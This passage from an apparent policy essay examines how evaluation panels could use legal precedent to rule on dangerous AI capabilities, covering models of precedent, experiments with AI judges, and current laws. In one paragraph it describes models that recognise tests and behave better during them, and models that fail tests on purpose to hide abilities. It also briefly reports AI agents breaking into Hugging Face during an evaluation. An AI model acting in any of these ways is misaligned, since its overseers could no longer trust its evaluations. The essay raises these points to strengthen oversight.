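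The earlier ruling would not bind a model with a ratio of 2.6 and a staff figure of 70%, however small the computing share. Its ratio is much higher than in the earlier case, but its staff figure is slightly weaker, and the result model doesn't allow strength on one measure to offset weakness on another. Each extra measure therefore gives a developer another way to avoid the precedent. If a new case had an independent 50% chance of being at least as strong on each measure, it would be at least as strong on all three about one time in eight. With ten measures, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. The true chances are higher because real measures tend to rise together as models improve, but a panel should still choose a few measures that matter.

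A court's stated reason can extend a ruling to cases with weaker facts than the one it decided. In Prakken's example, a taxpayer lived abroad for 30 months, and the court rules that 12 months is enough to change a person's tax residence. The ruling then covers a later taxpayer who stayed abroad for 24 months. Similarly, the panel could state that a ratio of at least 1.7 calls for safeguards when computing power explains no more than 30% of the gain.

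| Model | Progress ratio | Staff figure | Share explained by computing power | Bound by the result | Bound by the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded Case 1 | 1.9 | 75% | 20% | – | – |
| Model A | 2.1 | 80% | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Model B | 2.6 | 70% | 10% | No | Yes |
| Model C | 1.8 | 40% | 15% | No | Yes |
| Model D | 1.8 | 80% | 40% | No | No |

Under this version of the reason model, which Prakken proposes as the easiest to apply, any measure the panel leaves out of its reason stops mattering. The panel could not excuse Model C on the ground that only 40% of its staff thought it replaced junior researchers. If that seems too rigid, the panel can specify that a staff figure below, say, 50% counts against safeguards, and can then use such a figure to distinguish a new case from the earlier one. Prakken warns that such cut-offs are often hard to set in general. Most people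 would agree that a progress ratio of 1.6 is more worrying than 1.4, but they might disagree on whether 1.4 counts for or against safeguards.

### When evaluations cannot be compared

All of this assumes that a score means the same thing in both cases. AI evaluations change much more from one case to the next than a unit like the month, which is the same length in every tax case about time spent abroad.

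Developers often revise a test between models. In August 2024 OpenAI released a checked and corrected selection of tasks from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The same GPT-4o model, with the same supporting software, scored 16% on the original test and 33% on the new version. A panel that compared the two scores directly might wrongly conclude that a dangerous ability had doubled.

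When a test has changed since the earlier ruling, the best remedy is to run the earlier model on the new version. Suppose a panel required safeguards for a model that scored 60%, and a new model scores 70% on a revised test. If the old model scores 75% on the revised test, the new one is weaker and the ruling does not bind it. Retesting is possible only if the first developer keeps its model and lets someone test it again, which the panel could require in its ruling. A developer may be reluctant to help a rival, so comparisons would be harder across companies than within one.

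Better elicitation causes a similar problem. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. One tester could report 20% and another 89% for the same ability. The graded model still works if the panel treats elicitation as a separate measure, so that a given score is more alarming when the testers put in less effort to get it. A developer whose model scored 25% after one attempt could not then rely on a ruling that excused a model scoring 30% after ten.

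Reassuring rulings based on a saturated test can be dangerous precedents. Suppose a panel decides that a model scoring 97% on a written test does not need stronger safeguards. Under that ruling, far more capable models with about the same score would also be exempt. To prevent this, the panel could record such scores as "90% or more" and not accept them as evidence that a developer's model is no stronger than an earlier one.

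The hardest problem is a model that recognises when it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote, partway through an evaluation, that it thought it was being tested. Suppose one model never recognises tests and misbehaves in 5% of them. A second recognises half of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Both have a measured rate of 5%, but the second would misbehave twice as often in real use if it never mistook real use for a test. A model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, but faking an ability it lacked would be much harder. A panel should therefore rely more readily on a high score than on a low one, and should ask for evidence about test recognition before it applies a reassuring precedent.

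The panel also has to decide what to do when no one has measured something. In the trade secrets cases, bribery counts for the owner of the secret, but its absence does not count for the rival. Mullins adds that a court may lack information and should not always treat what no one has shown as false. This affects o2 in particular. METR, for example, restricted its estimate to the well-specified tasks it measured, which does not show that the gains stopped there. If a panel treated missing evidence about other tasks as proof of o2, developers would benefit from leaving those tasks untested. The panel should accept o2 only when someone has looked for broader gains and failed to find them.

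### Whether an adjudicator can always find a difference

The rules of common-law distinguishing can look very weak, because no two cases are identical and a clever adjudicator might always find some reason to depart from a precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later court's narrower ruling must keep the factors in the earlier ruling and still support the earlier result, but the court can add any new fact as a condition. If the first developer was based in California and the second is based in London, a panel that thinks Case 1 was wrong could confine that ruling to developers in California.

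The encyclopedia's reply is that a court must treat the precedent as correct while it considers the difference. The court can distinguish the new case only if the new fact gives a better argument against the earlier decision than the facts of the earlier case did. An office in London has no bearing on how fast AI is speeding up research, so a panel that relied on it would be implying that Case 1 was wrong from the start. This rules out silly distinctions, but it relies on the panel to compare the strength of reasons honestly. The legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that such comparisons are generally possible.

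Two other philosophers have suggested stricter tests. Joseph Raz would let a court make only the changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Frederick Schauer favours a presumption against distinguishing. According to the encyclopedia, judges do not regard themselves as bound in either way. That is a good objection to either test as a description of English or American law, but a new panel could write either one into its own rules. Schauer's presumption seems especially suitable when the earlier ruling required safeguards and a developer wants to avoid them, because wrongly exempting the developer could do more harm than wrongly refusing an exemption.

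A closed list of factors limits the panel more firmly. If only s1, s2, o1 and o2 count, a panel that has decided Cases 1, 2 and 3 cannot avoid those rulings by distinguishing a new case, whichever of the nine combinations it presents. Adjudicators and developers would both know this in advance. But a closed list adapts poorly to new problems. A list written in 2024 might have had no factor for models that recognise tests, and the panel would then have had to ignore the problem or put it in the wrong category.

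The panel could instead keep the list of factors closed for any case already before it and add new ones only at fixed times, after public comment. This would prevent it from inventing a factor to help or hurt a particular developer. The panel might need an emergency exception for a serious danger that no one foresaw, and it would be sensible to allow that exception only for strengthening safeguards.

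If the list stays open, the main protection is the duty to apply each new distinction in later cases. Suppose a panel excuses a favoured developer on the ground that its recent hiring of many researchers outweighs s1. The panel must then excuse a less favoured rival with the same factors, and the developer's competitors would have good reason to remind the panel of this. The duty discourages unprincipled distinctions, although it may not deter a panel whose members are about to leave. A panel could also apply a bad distinction consistently for years. If it let enough new factors outweigh s1, Case 1 would remain formally valid but affect almost no one.

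These replies all concern how a panel weighs factors, but a determined adjudicator can avoid a precedent earlier, when deciding which factors are present. Instead of arguing that o2 should outweigh s1, the panel can find that a developer's gains are confined to well-specified tasks. Both models take such findings as given. An adjudicator can also avoid a precedent by choosing how to describe a factor. In the encyclopedia's example, the ginger beer in Donoghue's case was a drink, but also something to consume and an article that could injure someone if its maker was careless. Likewise, s1 might refer to growth on Anthropic's own benchmark index or to any credible sign that progress has nearly doubled.

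A panel can narrow this gap by defining each factor with examples and stating the evidence for every finding. It can also have two people read each record separately and list the factors they find before they know which outcome those factors would force. If they often disagree about whether o2 is present, the panel needs a better definition of o2 before it can expect consistent rulings from either model.

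## Experiments with precedent and with AI judges

Formal models can show what a panel's earlier rulings require, but they cannot predict whether people given precedents will decide more alike than people given a written rule. That has to be tested by experiment. The closest experiments so far concern social media posts, a wargame and research proposals, so applying their results to dangerous capabilities requires some care.

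### Past decisions against written guidelines

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a simple form of precedent that they first circulated in 2023. Software finds the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new case. The decision-maker marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable, without giving reasons. The prevailing outcome among the precedents then becomes the decision, even if the decision-maker disagrees with it.

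Thirty-five Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from communities they followed, and 60 paid online workers rated how toxic posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants worked from past cases and others from written guidelines. A moderation decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating if it matched the average rating from people with similar experience of online abuse. Chen and Zhang also gave both tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now far behind the best models.

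| Gain in accuracy from using precedents, in percentage points | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation, r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderation, r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderation, r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, for raters who often see abuse but have not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, for raters who have been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

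These are large gains from small samples. The human result for r/Coronavirus rests on a single batch of ten comments.

The participants who used precedents also gave their own decision after reading the past cases, without having to follow them. In the four groups where precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on guidelines, so the benefit came from being bound by the precedents. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people discuss personal conflicts. Free decisions beat the guidelines there by 20 points, but decisions bound by precedent did not. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's moderators tolerate doubtful cases more than the other communities' moderators do.

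For an evaluation panel, the study's main weakness is how it defines a correct answer. The precedents and the answers came from the same body of past decisions, so any habit of the original moderators, good or bad, would raise the score of people who followed precedent. A panel that followed its own poor early rulings would likewise repeat them. Chen and Zhang also measured accuracy, not agreement between judges. Higher accuracy on a yes-or-no question usually brings more agreement. Two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time agree in 52% of cases, and if each is right 80% of the time, they agree in 68%.

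The method also needs many cases. At the 4 to 10 disputes a year estimated earlier for each subject, a panel would take one and a half to four years to collect 15 rulings. Even then, the software would retrieve every ruling the panel had made rather than choosing among them. Chen and Zhang found that accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three past cases, which is all a new panel would have.

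### Whether better rules would do as well

Chen and Zhang compared precedents with the communities' published guidelines. An experiment by two Reddit employees suggests that fuller guidelines might have narrowed the gap. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) used an AI model to check 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit against three versions of the same rules. For each decision, the model judged whether the opposite decision would also have been defensible. It judged that it would have been in 18.2% of cases with only the rules' headings, 8.8% with short descriptions and examples, and 7.4% with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples.

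Most of the improvement therefore came from a few sentences of explanation. The full text, the version most like a body of precedent, added only 1.4 points. A company could get much of the same benefit by explaining what it means by "significantly help", without setting up a panel. However, the moderators of r/AskReddit had refined their rules for more than a decade on a huge number of cases. The result also depends on one AI model's assessments of what is defensible, which correlated reasonably well (0.66) with those of 121 people, but on only 30 cases.

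The same study casts doubt on measuring quality by agreement with past decisions. In a sample weighted towards contested posts, a moderation model's decisions differed from those of human moderators 6,760 times. The auditing model classified the moderation model's decision as one the rules could support in 81% of those cases. Scoring the moderation model only against the human moderators would have counted all 6,760 disagreements as errors.

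### Which similarities matter

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, explains why cases might still add something to a principle. A developer that tells a model to be "just" leaves the model to work out what justice means in each new situation. Examples of just decisions narrow the range of possible meanings. Caputo draws on the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that general words have a core of clear uses surrounded by doubtful ones. He also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people can agree on the outcome of a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. For example, two biologists might never agree on how to define significant help, but both might say a model had given it if novices relied on the model to get through every step of a difficult protocol.

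As Sunstein recognised, cases don't show which of their similarities matter, so someone has to judge. To get that judgement from experts, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, collected 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot and discussed them with 20 legal experts, who named the facts that would change their view of a good answer. For a question about a mobile game company that sells user data, these facts included where the company operated and whether children played the game. GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one such fact at a time. In the last step, members of the public would rate possible answers and correct the variations.

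This proposal describes how to build a collection of cases but doesn't test whether the collection makes decisions more consistent. The method could still help a panel that has few real disputes. Ten disputes, with four factors varied three ways each, would yield 120 hypothetical cases. Because a ruling on an invented model doesn't affect any company, the panel might be stricter than it would be with a real release at stake. It would be sensible to treat such rulings as persuasive rather than binding until a real case confirmed them.

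Caputo, who has since begun working with the same team, objects that starting with experts builds in their biases and excludes other people's views. This objection is fair when deciding how a chatbot should treat its users, but weaker when judging whether a laboratory protocol would work, because most people have no basis for an opinion on that. The public should also have a say in how much extra risk to accept, and if only biologists write the list of factors, they could settle that question without anyone noticing.

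A recent experiment shows how a model can pick up the wrong similarity. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had preferred. The models received a written scoring guide, examples of researchers' past preferences, or both. Adding examples to the guide raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, but lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The test has only 92 pairs, so chance could explain much of these changes. The models' written explanations are more informative. Baig and colleagues found that models with examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Precedents would be of little use to a panel that learned from them only what its predecessors liked. But the models did not have to follow the examples, so the experiment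 does not contradict Chen and Zhang's result for binding precedents.

### How much discretion changes the outcome

Precedent is one way of limiting an adjudicator's discretion. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured what happens when a judge has more or less discretion. Wargame designers have long had to decide how much discretion to give umpires, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check the umpires' rulings against. In the 1820s, umpires of the game Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many used their own judgement instead because the tables were too slow.

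Epstein used nine runs of an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Epstein's consultancy designs such exercises. Scripted players attempted 378 actions. For each one, the player stated the chance of success and listed points for and against. An adjudicator turned this into a target for the roll of a 20-sided die, which decided whether the action succeeded.

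Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and changed only the adjudicator. In the first version, a fixed rulebook used a formula to set the target from the player's stated odds and arguments. In the second, an AI judge started from the formula and could adjust its result within limits, giving reasons. In the third, the judge set the target freely. In the fourth, four AI models from different companies each ruled freely and separately, and the median of their odds set the target.

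In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60% chance of success and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets the target at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, deciding freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

| Adjudicator | Outcomes changed when the same judge ruled again | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's, of 378 | Net change in successes |
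|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, adjusting the rulebook | 2.9% | 19 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjusting the rulebook | 6.1% | 18 | +8 |
| Opus 5, deciding freely | 15.9% | 47 | +9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, deciding freely | 13.5% | 44 | −20 |
| Panel of four models | Not measured | 40 | +8 |

Judges that started from the rulebook were much more stable. Copying the rulebook doesn't fully explain this, because Opus was more stable than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's basic target in only 16% of its rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini. Changing the judge had less effect than starting from the rulebook. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed outcomes about 3 percentage points more often than rerunning the same judge, a difference too small to confirm with nine games.

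The panel's result shows why overall totals can mislead. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Anyone who compared only the success rates, 72% and 74%, would have concluded that the panel and the rulebook agreed. Evaluation panels could have the same problem. Two panels could each rule that 4 of the same 12 models had crossed a threshold without having picked any of the same models.

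Epstein did not run the panel a second time, so the experiment can't show whether four judges are more consistent than one. Leaving out one member changed 3.8% of outcomes on average, which shows only that no single member dominated. Disagreement within the panel, measured by the spread of its members' odds, had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the outcome differed from the rulebook's.

Conclusions based on few rulings were easier to overturn. One published finding from the exercise depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time a judge ruled again. Another depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one game on one repeat. A capability determination that depends mainly on a few expert sessions, as Anthropic's did for Mythos 5.1, may be fragile for the same reason.

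None of this tests accumulated precedent. Each judge could see its own earlier rulings in the same game but did not have to follow them, and no ruling carried over to another game. Free judges still changed about one outcome in seven when they ruled again. That fits Chen and Zhang's finding that seeing past decisions is not enough, although Epstein did not include judges who could not see them for comparison.

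The percentages would probably not carry over to disputes about AI capabilities either. In the game, when two rulings set different targets, the outcome changes only if the die lands between them, so many disagreements had no effect. Disagreements within a panel over a close case would affect the outcome more directly.

The experiment also doesn't show which rulings were right. The rulebook was perfectly repeatable, but its formula used the player's own estimate of the odds without checking it, so a player who claimed a 90% chance faced a target of 3 instead of 9. A panel that accepted a developer's risk estimate in the same way would rule consistently, but its rulings would be almost useless.

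### Whether an AI could be the adjudicator

An AI judge could rule on the same file a hundred times, so its consistency would be easy to measure. It could also start work as soon as a developer submitted its results. The TASTE benchmark gives some idea of whether its judgement would be good enough. In August 2026 the best model Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, only narrowly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would manage 77%. No other leading model in the test did clearly better than guessing.

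These results are discouraging for human panels too. The benchmark includes only pairs for which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Across all judgements, researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other agreed 53% of the time. After researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, separate pairs agreed 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. An evaluation panel would exist largely to decide the cases on which experts are unsure, which a benchmark can leave out.

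The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before their discussions. A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A panel would have days for each case and would judge finished tests, whereas the value of a research proposal depends on what the research will find. Models might be better at judging finished tests, but *TASTE* does not measure this.

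The models also showed faults that would matter in any subject. Reversing the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests 14 models on choices in research and engineering, reports that many change their answer when the order changes, and it counts an answer as correct only if it is right in both orders. An AI adjudicator should be checked the same way, with the developer's submission first in one run and the critic's first in another. If the ruling changes, a person should take over the case.

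AI judges may also underreport uncertainty. The members of Epstein's panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. For an evaluation panel, "the evidence does not settle this" is often the most important finding, because the panel must then decide the case by the burden of proof. A judge that always picks a side would hide unclear cases such as Claude Opus 4's.

Using several models doesn't guarantee independent opinions. In a separate test on Australian clinical policy, Epstein found that eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer, and an AI auditor agreed with them rather than with the official source. Having a developer's model judge that developer's results also creates an obvious conflict of interest. Earlier research that Epstein cites found that models favour their own writing, and do so more strongly when they are better at recognising it. Companies also keep updating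 their models, so a panel might be unable to recreate an AI judge a year after its ruling.

For now, AI looks more useful as a clerk than as a judge. It could find similar rulings, list the factors in a new file, and warn a human panel when a draft decision seems to conflict with an earlier one. People can check this work against the documents much more easily than they can check a final judgement about whether a model's help is significant.

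### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives several expert panels the same evaluation results and varies only whether they have a threshold, precedents or both. Organisers of such an experiment could build case files from about ten real disputes, such as the 2026 determinations on Mythos 5, by removing the names and changing one factor at a time, as Feng and colleagues did with legal questions. They could, for example, make 50 files on known biological weapons, each containing test scores, any volunteer study, a description of the elicitation, and short submissions from a developer and a critic.

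A senior panel would rule on 20 of the files and publish its reasons. A separate team would study the same 20 files for the same number of days and write a detailed threshold. The equal effort matters because O'Herlihy and Català's results suggest that fuller guidance of any kind reduces ambiguity.

Twelve new panels of three experts would then rule on the other 30 files without conferring. Four panels would get the threshold, four the precedents and four both. For the first six files, every panel would get only the words "significantly help", to show whether the groups differed from the start. Panels with precedents would record their own view before applying them, so organisers could separate the effect of reading a precedent from the effect of having to follow it. At two hours a file, the 36 experts would need 60 hours each, or 270 working days in total.

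The main measure would be how often panels in the same group agreed on each file, corrected for chance. Organisers could also detect some mistakes without knowing the right answers. They could include pairs of files in which one model is at least as dangerous as the other on every measure. A panel that required safeguards only for the less dangerous model would be wrong under any reading of "significantly". Other pairs could differ only in the developer's nationality or the order of the submissions. A few files could describe older models whose abilities later studies have made clearer.

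The last eight files would test adaptability. Each would contain something new to both the senior panel and the people who wrote the threshold, such as a model that recognises when it is being tested. Panels might agree more on the familiar files when using thresholds and more on the new ones when using precedents, which would favour using both. But panels given both might agree least, because each could follow whichever source supported its first impression. A company that adopted both would then need to say which takes priority.

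The panels would know that no release depended on them, so the experiment would not reproduce the commercial pressure of a real case. It would also reliably detect only large effects. If the difference in agreement between two methods had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across files, 24 test files would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 17 points. Doubling the test files to 48 would lower the detectable difference to about 12 points but would nearly double the experts' time.

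## Who would rule, and which cases would reach them

An experiment could give neutral experts a complete set of files, but a real system would have to draw its adjudicators from organizations with their own interests. Those adjudicators would rule only on the cases somebody sent them, so even careful rulings could create misleading precedent if the cases were unrepresentative.

### Six possible adjudicators

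Company officers now decide almost every case. The alternatives are a company's board or safety committee, outside reviewers the company invites, government-licensed auditors, regulators, and courts.

| Adjudicator | Independence | Access to evidence | Expertise | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | Low | Full | High | Days | Can hold back a release |
| Company board or safety committee | Some | Full, if members ask | Mixed | Weeks | Can overrule the officers |
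| Invited reviewers | Fairly high | Whatever the company shows them | High | Weeks to months | Publicity only |
| Licensed auditors | Depends on who pays them | Wide, if the law grants it | High, but few people qualify | Months | Can refer a case to a regulator |
| Regulators | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | By legal demand | Hard to recruit | Weeks to years | Fines and orders |
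| Courts | Highest | By legal demand | Low without expert witnesses | Years | Damages, fines and injunctions |

Decision-makers who are more independent of the company tend to have less access and work more slowly. A company officer can read any log the same afternoon but may own shares that rise with a successful release, while a judge has no such stake but knows little about laboratory protocols. Anthropic assessed a new release about every three weeks in 2026, so a workable system would probably need outsiders to decide from a record that company staff assemble, with penalties for omissions.

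### How Anthropic decides now

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can elect most of the board. The two officers therefore draft the thresholds they apply, and adjudicators who can reword a rule between cases seldom need to argue that a new case differs from a precedent.

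The board and the trust normally hear of a decision after the officers have made it. They must approve a Risk Report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, that is, on the claim that Anthropic adds little to a danger other developers already create.

A Risk Report must get outside review if it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. The rule does not require review when Anthropic thinks a model falls just short of the threshold, which is when an outside opinion would be most useful. It also did not require METR's 2026 reviews of automated research, because Anthropic had not yet declared that any model had crossed the threshold.

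Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead and must have reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with its staff. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

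They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Their review must cover whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to a point where they disagree with the company. The review resembles a published dissent, but Anthropic does not have to change its decision or answer the criticism. The policy also does not name anyone outside the company to decide what counts as confidential.

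Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, after the officers have already decided. Anthropic hopes to complete outside review before the board's stage and may later require it. In practice the delay has been longer than 30 days. METR's November review covered models that existed on 15 July, 113 days earlier. The review rules apply only to Risk Reports, not to system cards, where Anthropic announces most of its determinations. Separately, a third party checks each year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

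Anthropic would still prefer third parties to judge safety arguments and decide which developers must submit them. Until governments arrange this, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do the job by voluntary agreement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such auditors would need and defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. A panel could use this scale in each ruling to state how thoroughly the record had been verified, so that later panels would know how far to trust it.

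A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. If two auditors read "adequate" differently, such a body could also decide which reading becomes precedent, much as an appeal court does.

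### What the law provides

| Law or proposal | Can anyone rule on an evaluation result before release? | Must anyone publish reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, though a court may interpret the developer's framework later | Only the court, in its judgment |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, with a similar role for courts | Only the court, in its judgment |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, the European Commission | A formal decision needs reasons, but a decision not to act does not |
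| FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US Congress | Partly, through licensed verifiers and the Commerce Secretary | Yes, with redactions |
| Current UK arrangements | No | No |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law lets companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and it gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Those steps would give an adjudicator better evidence, but California would still have to appoint an adjudicator.

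New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar plan and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature's original 2025 version also banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final law leaves out that ban. Judges would have had to decide what evaluation results showed under it, and so would have built up precedents on the subject.

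Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept and to send the Commission a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model itself, order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending a reasoned alert about a model. But if the Commission reads a developer's report and decides to do nothing, other developers may never learn why the evidence was good enough.

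The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a U.S. draft law that two members of Congress, one Republican and one Democrat, released in 2026. A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. Its strictest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

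The developer would have 14 days to reply to a report, and the verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on the reply. The developer would also have to publish the report. If a federal or participating state official thought a redaction went too far, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review it and could read the hidden passage, so the developer would no longer have the final say over what the public sees.

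In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90. The Secretary would have to publish any final order and state the facts and main reasons in it. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof and would have to show the developer all the information behind the order. This procedure is much closer to a court's than the one the National Security Agency now uses for its designations, which rest partly on classified tests.

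The House bill would still not create a system of precedent. Verifiers would assess a company's whole approach to risk and would not have to rule separately on each disputed result. The bill also would not oblige them to follow earlier reports, whether their own or other verifiers'. The Under Secretary could add that duty when writing the minimum requirements for assessments.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor wanted a committee session in September and new text on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If Congress does not pass the bill before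 the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

It would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside auditing. The earlier draft limited this ban to three years, but the July text sets no end date. A state that found the federal verifiers too lenient could not then require developers to answer to its own panel.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a respected testing body, but no law gives it authority over developers, so it cannot make a company act when the two disagree about a model. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists ten gaps, including the lack of agreed risk thresholds, independent verification and any power to halt a release. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks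 society should accept.

### Courts and harm that has already happened

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri also thinks these decisions need public authority. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri proposes that citizens help write the principles that govern AI models and that "AI courts" apply them to concrete cases. Developers would then train models on the resulting case law. Abiri is concerned with legitimacy and argues that people have little reason to accept the authority of a system whose values a private company chose. This is a strong argument for public involvement in deciding how much risk the public should bear, but a weaker one for public involvement in deciding whether a study of sixty volunteers was large enough, since that depends more on statistical expertise than on public opinion.

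Ordinary courts already make case law about AI through tort, the law of civil wrongs. To win a negligence case, a claimant must usually show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused harm. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

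Suppose a $20 million safeguard would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, so a developer that omits the safeguard is negligent. But if the developer is worth $50 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is $5 million and it saves money by omitting the safeguard. Tort law therefore gives too little protection against the largest harms, even if every judge applies the formula correctly.

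Tort cases also usually begin after someone has suffered harm. A court can issue an injunction to prevent an injury, but the claimant normally has to show that the injury is likely and imminent, which is hard with ambiguous test results. Many lawsuits end without a ruling on the main question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court decided what care the companies should have taken.

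### Which disputes produce rulings

In 1984 the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why the cases that reach judgment are unlike the disputes that settle. In their model, each side estimates the claimant's chance of winning. They settle if the most the defendant will pay is at least as much as the least the claimant will accept. Let p_c and p_d be the claimant's and the defendant's estimates, J the sum at stake, C the two sides' total cost of a trial, and S their total cost of settling. They go to trial if

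(p_c − p_d) × J > C − S

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and a trial costs each side $15,000 while a settlement costs each $5,000. The two sides then go to trial only if the claimant's estimate of the chance that the claimant wins is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If the claimant estimates 95% and the defendant 90%, they settle. If the estimates are 65% and 40%, the claimant wants at least $55,000 to settle and the defendant will pay at most $50,000, so they go to court.

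Disagreements this large mostly arise in cases close to the line the court applies. If both sides' estimates are fairly accurate and their stakes are equal, about half the cases that reach judgment will fall on each side of the line, wherever it is. A lenient court and a strict one could therefore both rule for claimants about half the time. By the same logic, the share of models that a panel found to have crossed a threshold would be weak evidence of how strict the panel was.

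Real success rates often differ from 50%, partly because the stakes are unequal. American patients, for example, win only about a quarter of medical malpractice trials. If losing would cost the defendant in the example another $50,000 because the ruling would count against it in later cases, the defendant would pay up to $70,000 to avoid a judgment, and the dispute would settle. In 1974, the legal scholar Marc Galanter described how parties that are often in court gain an advantage by settling cases likely to produce bad precedents for them and fighting those likely to produce good ones.

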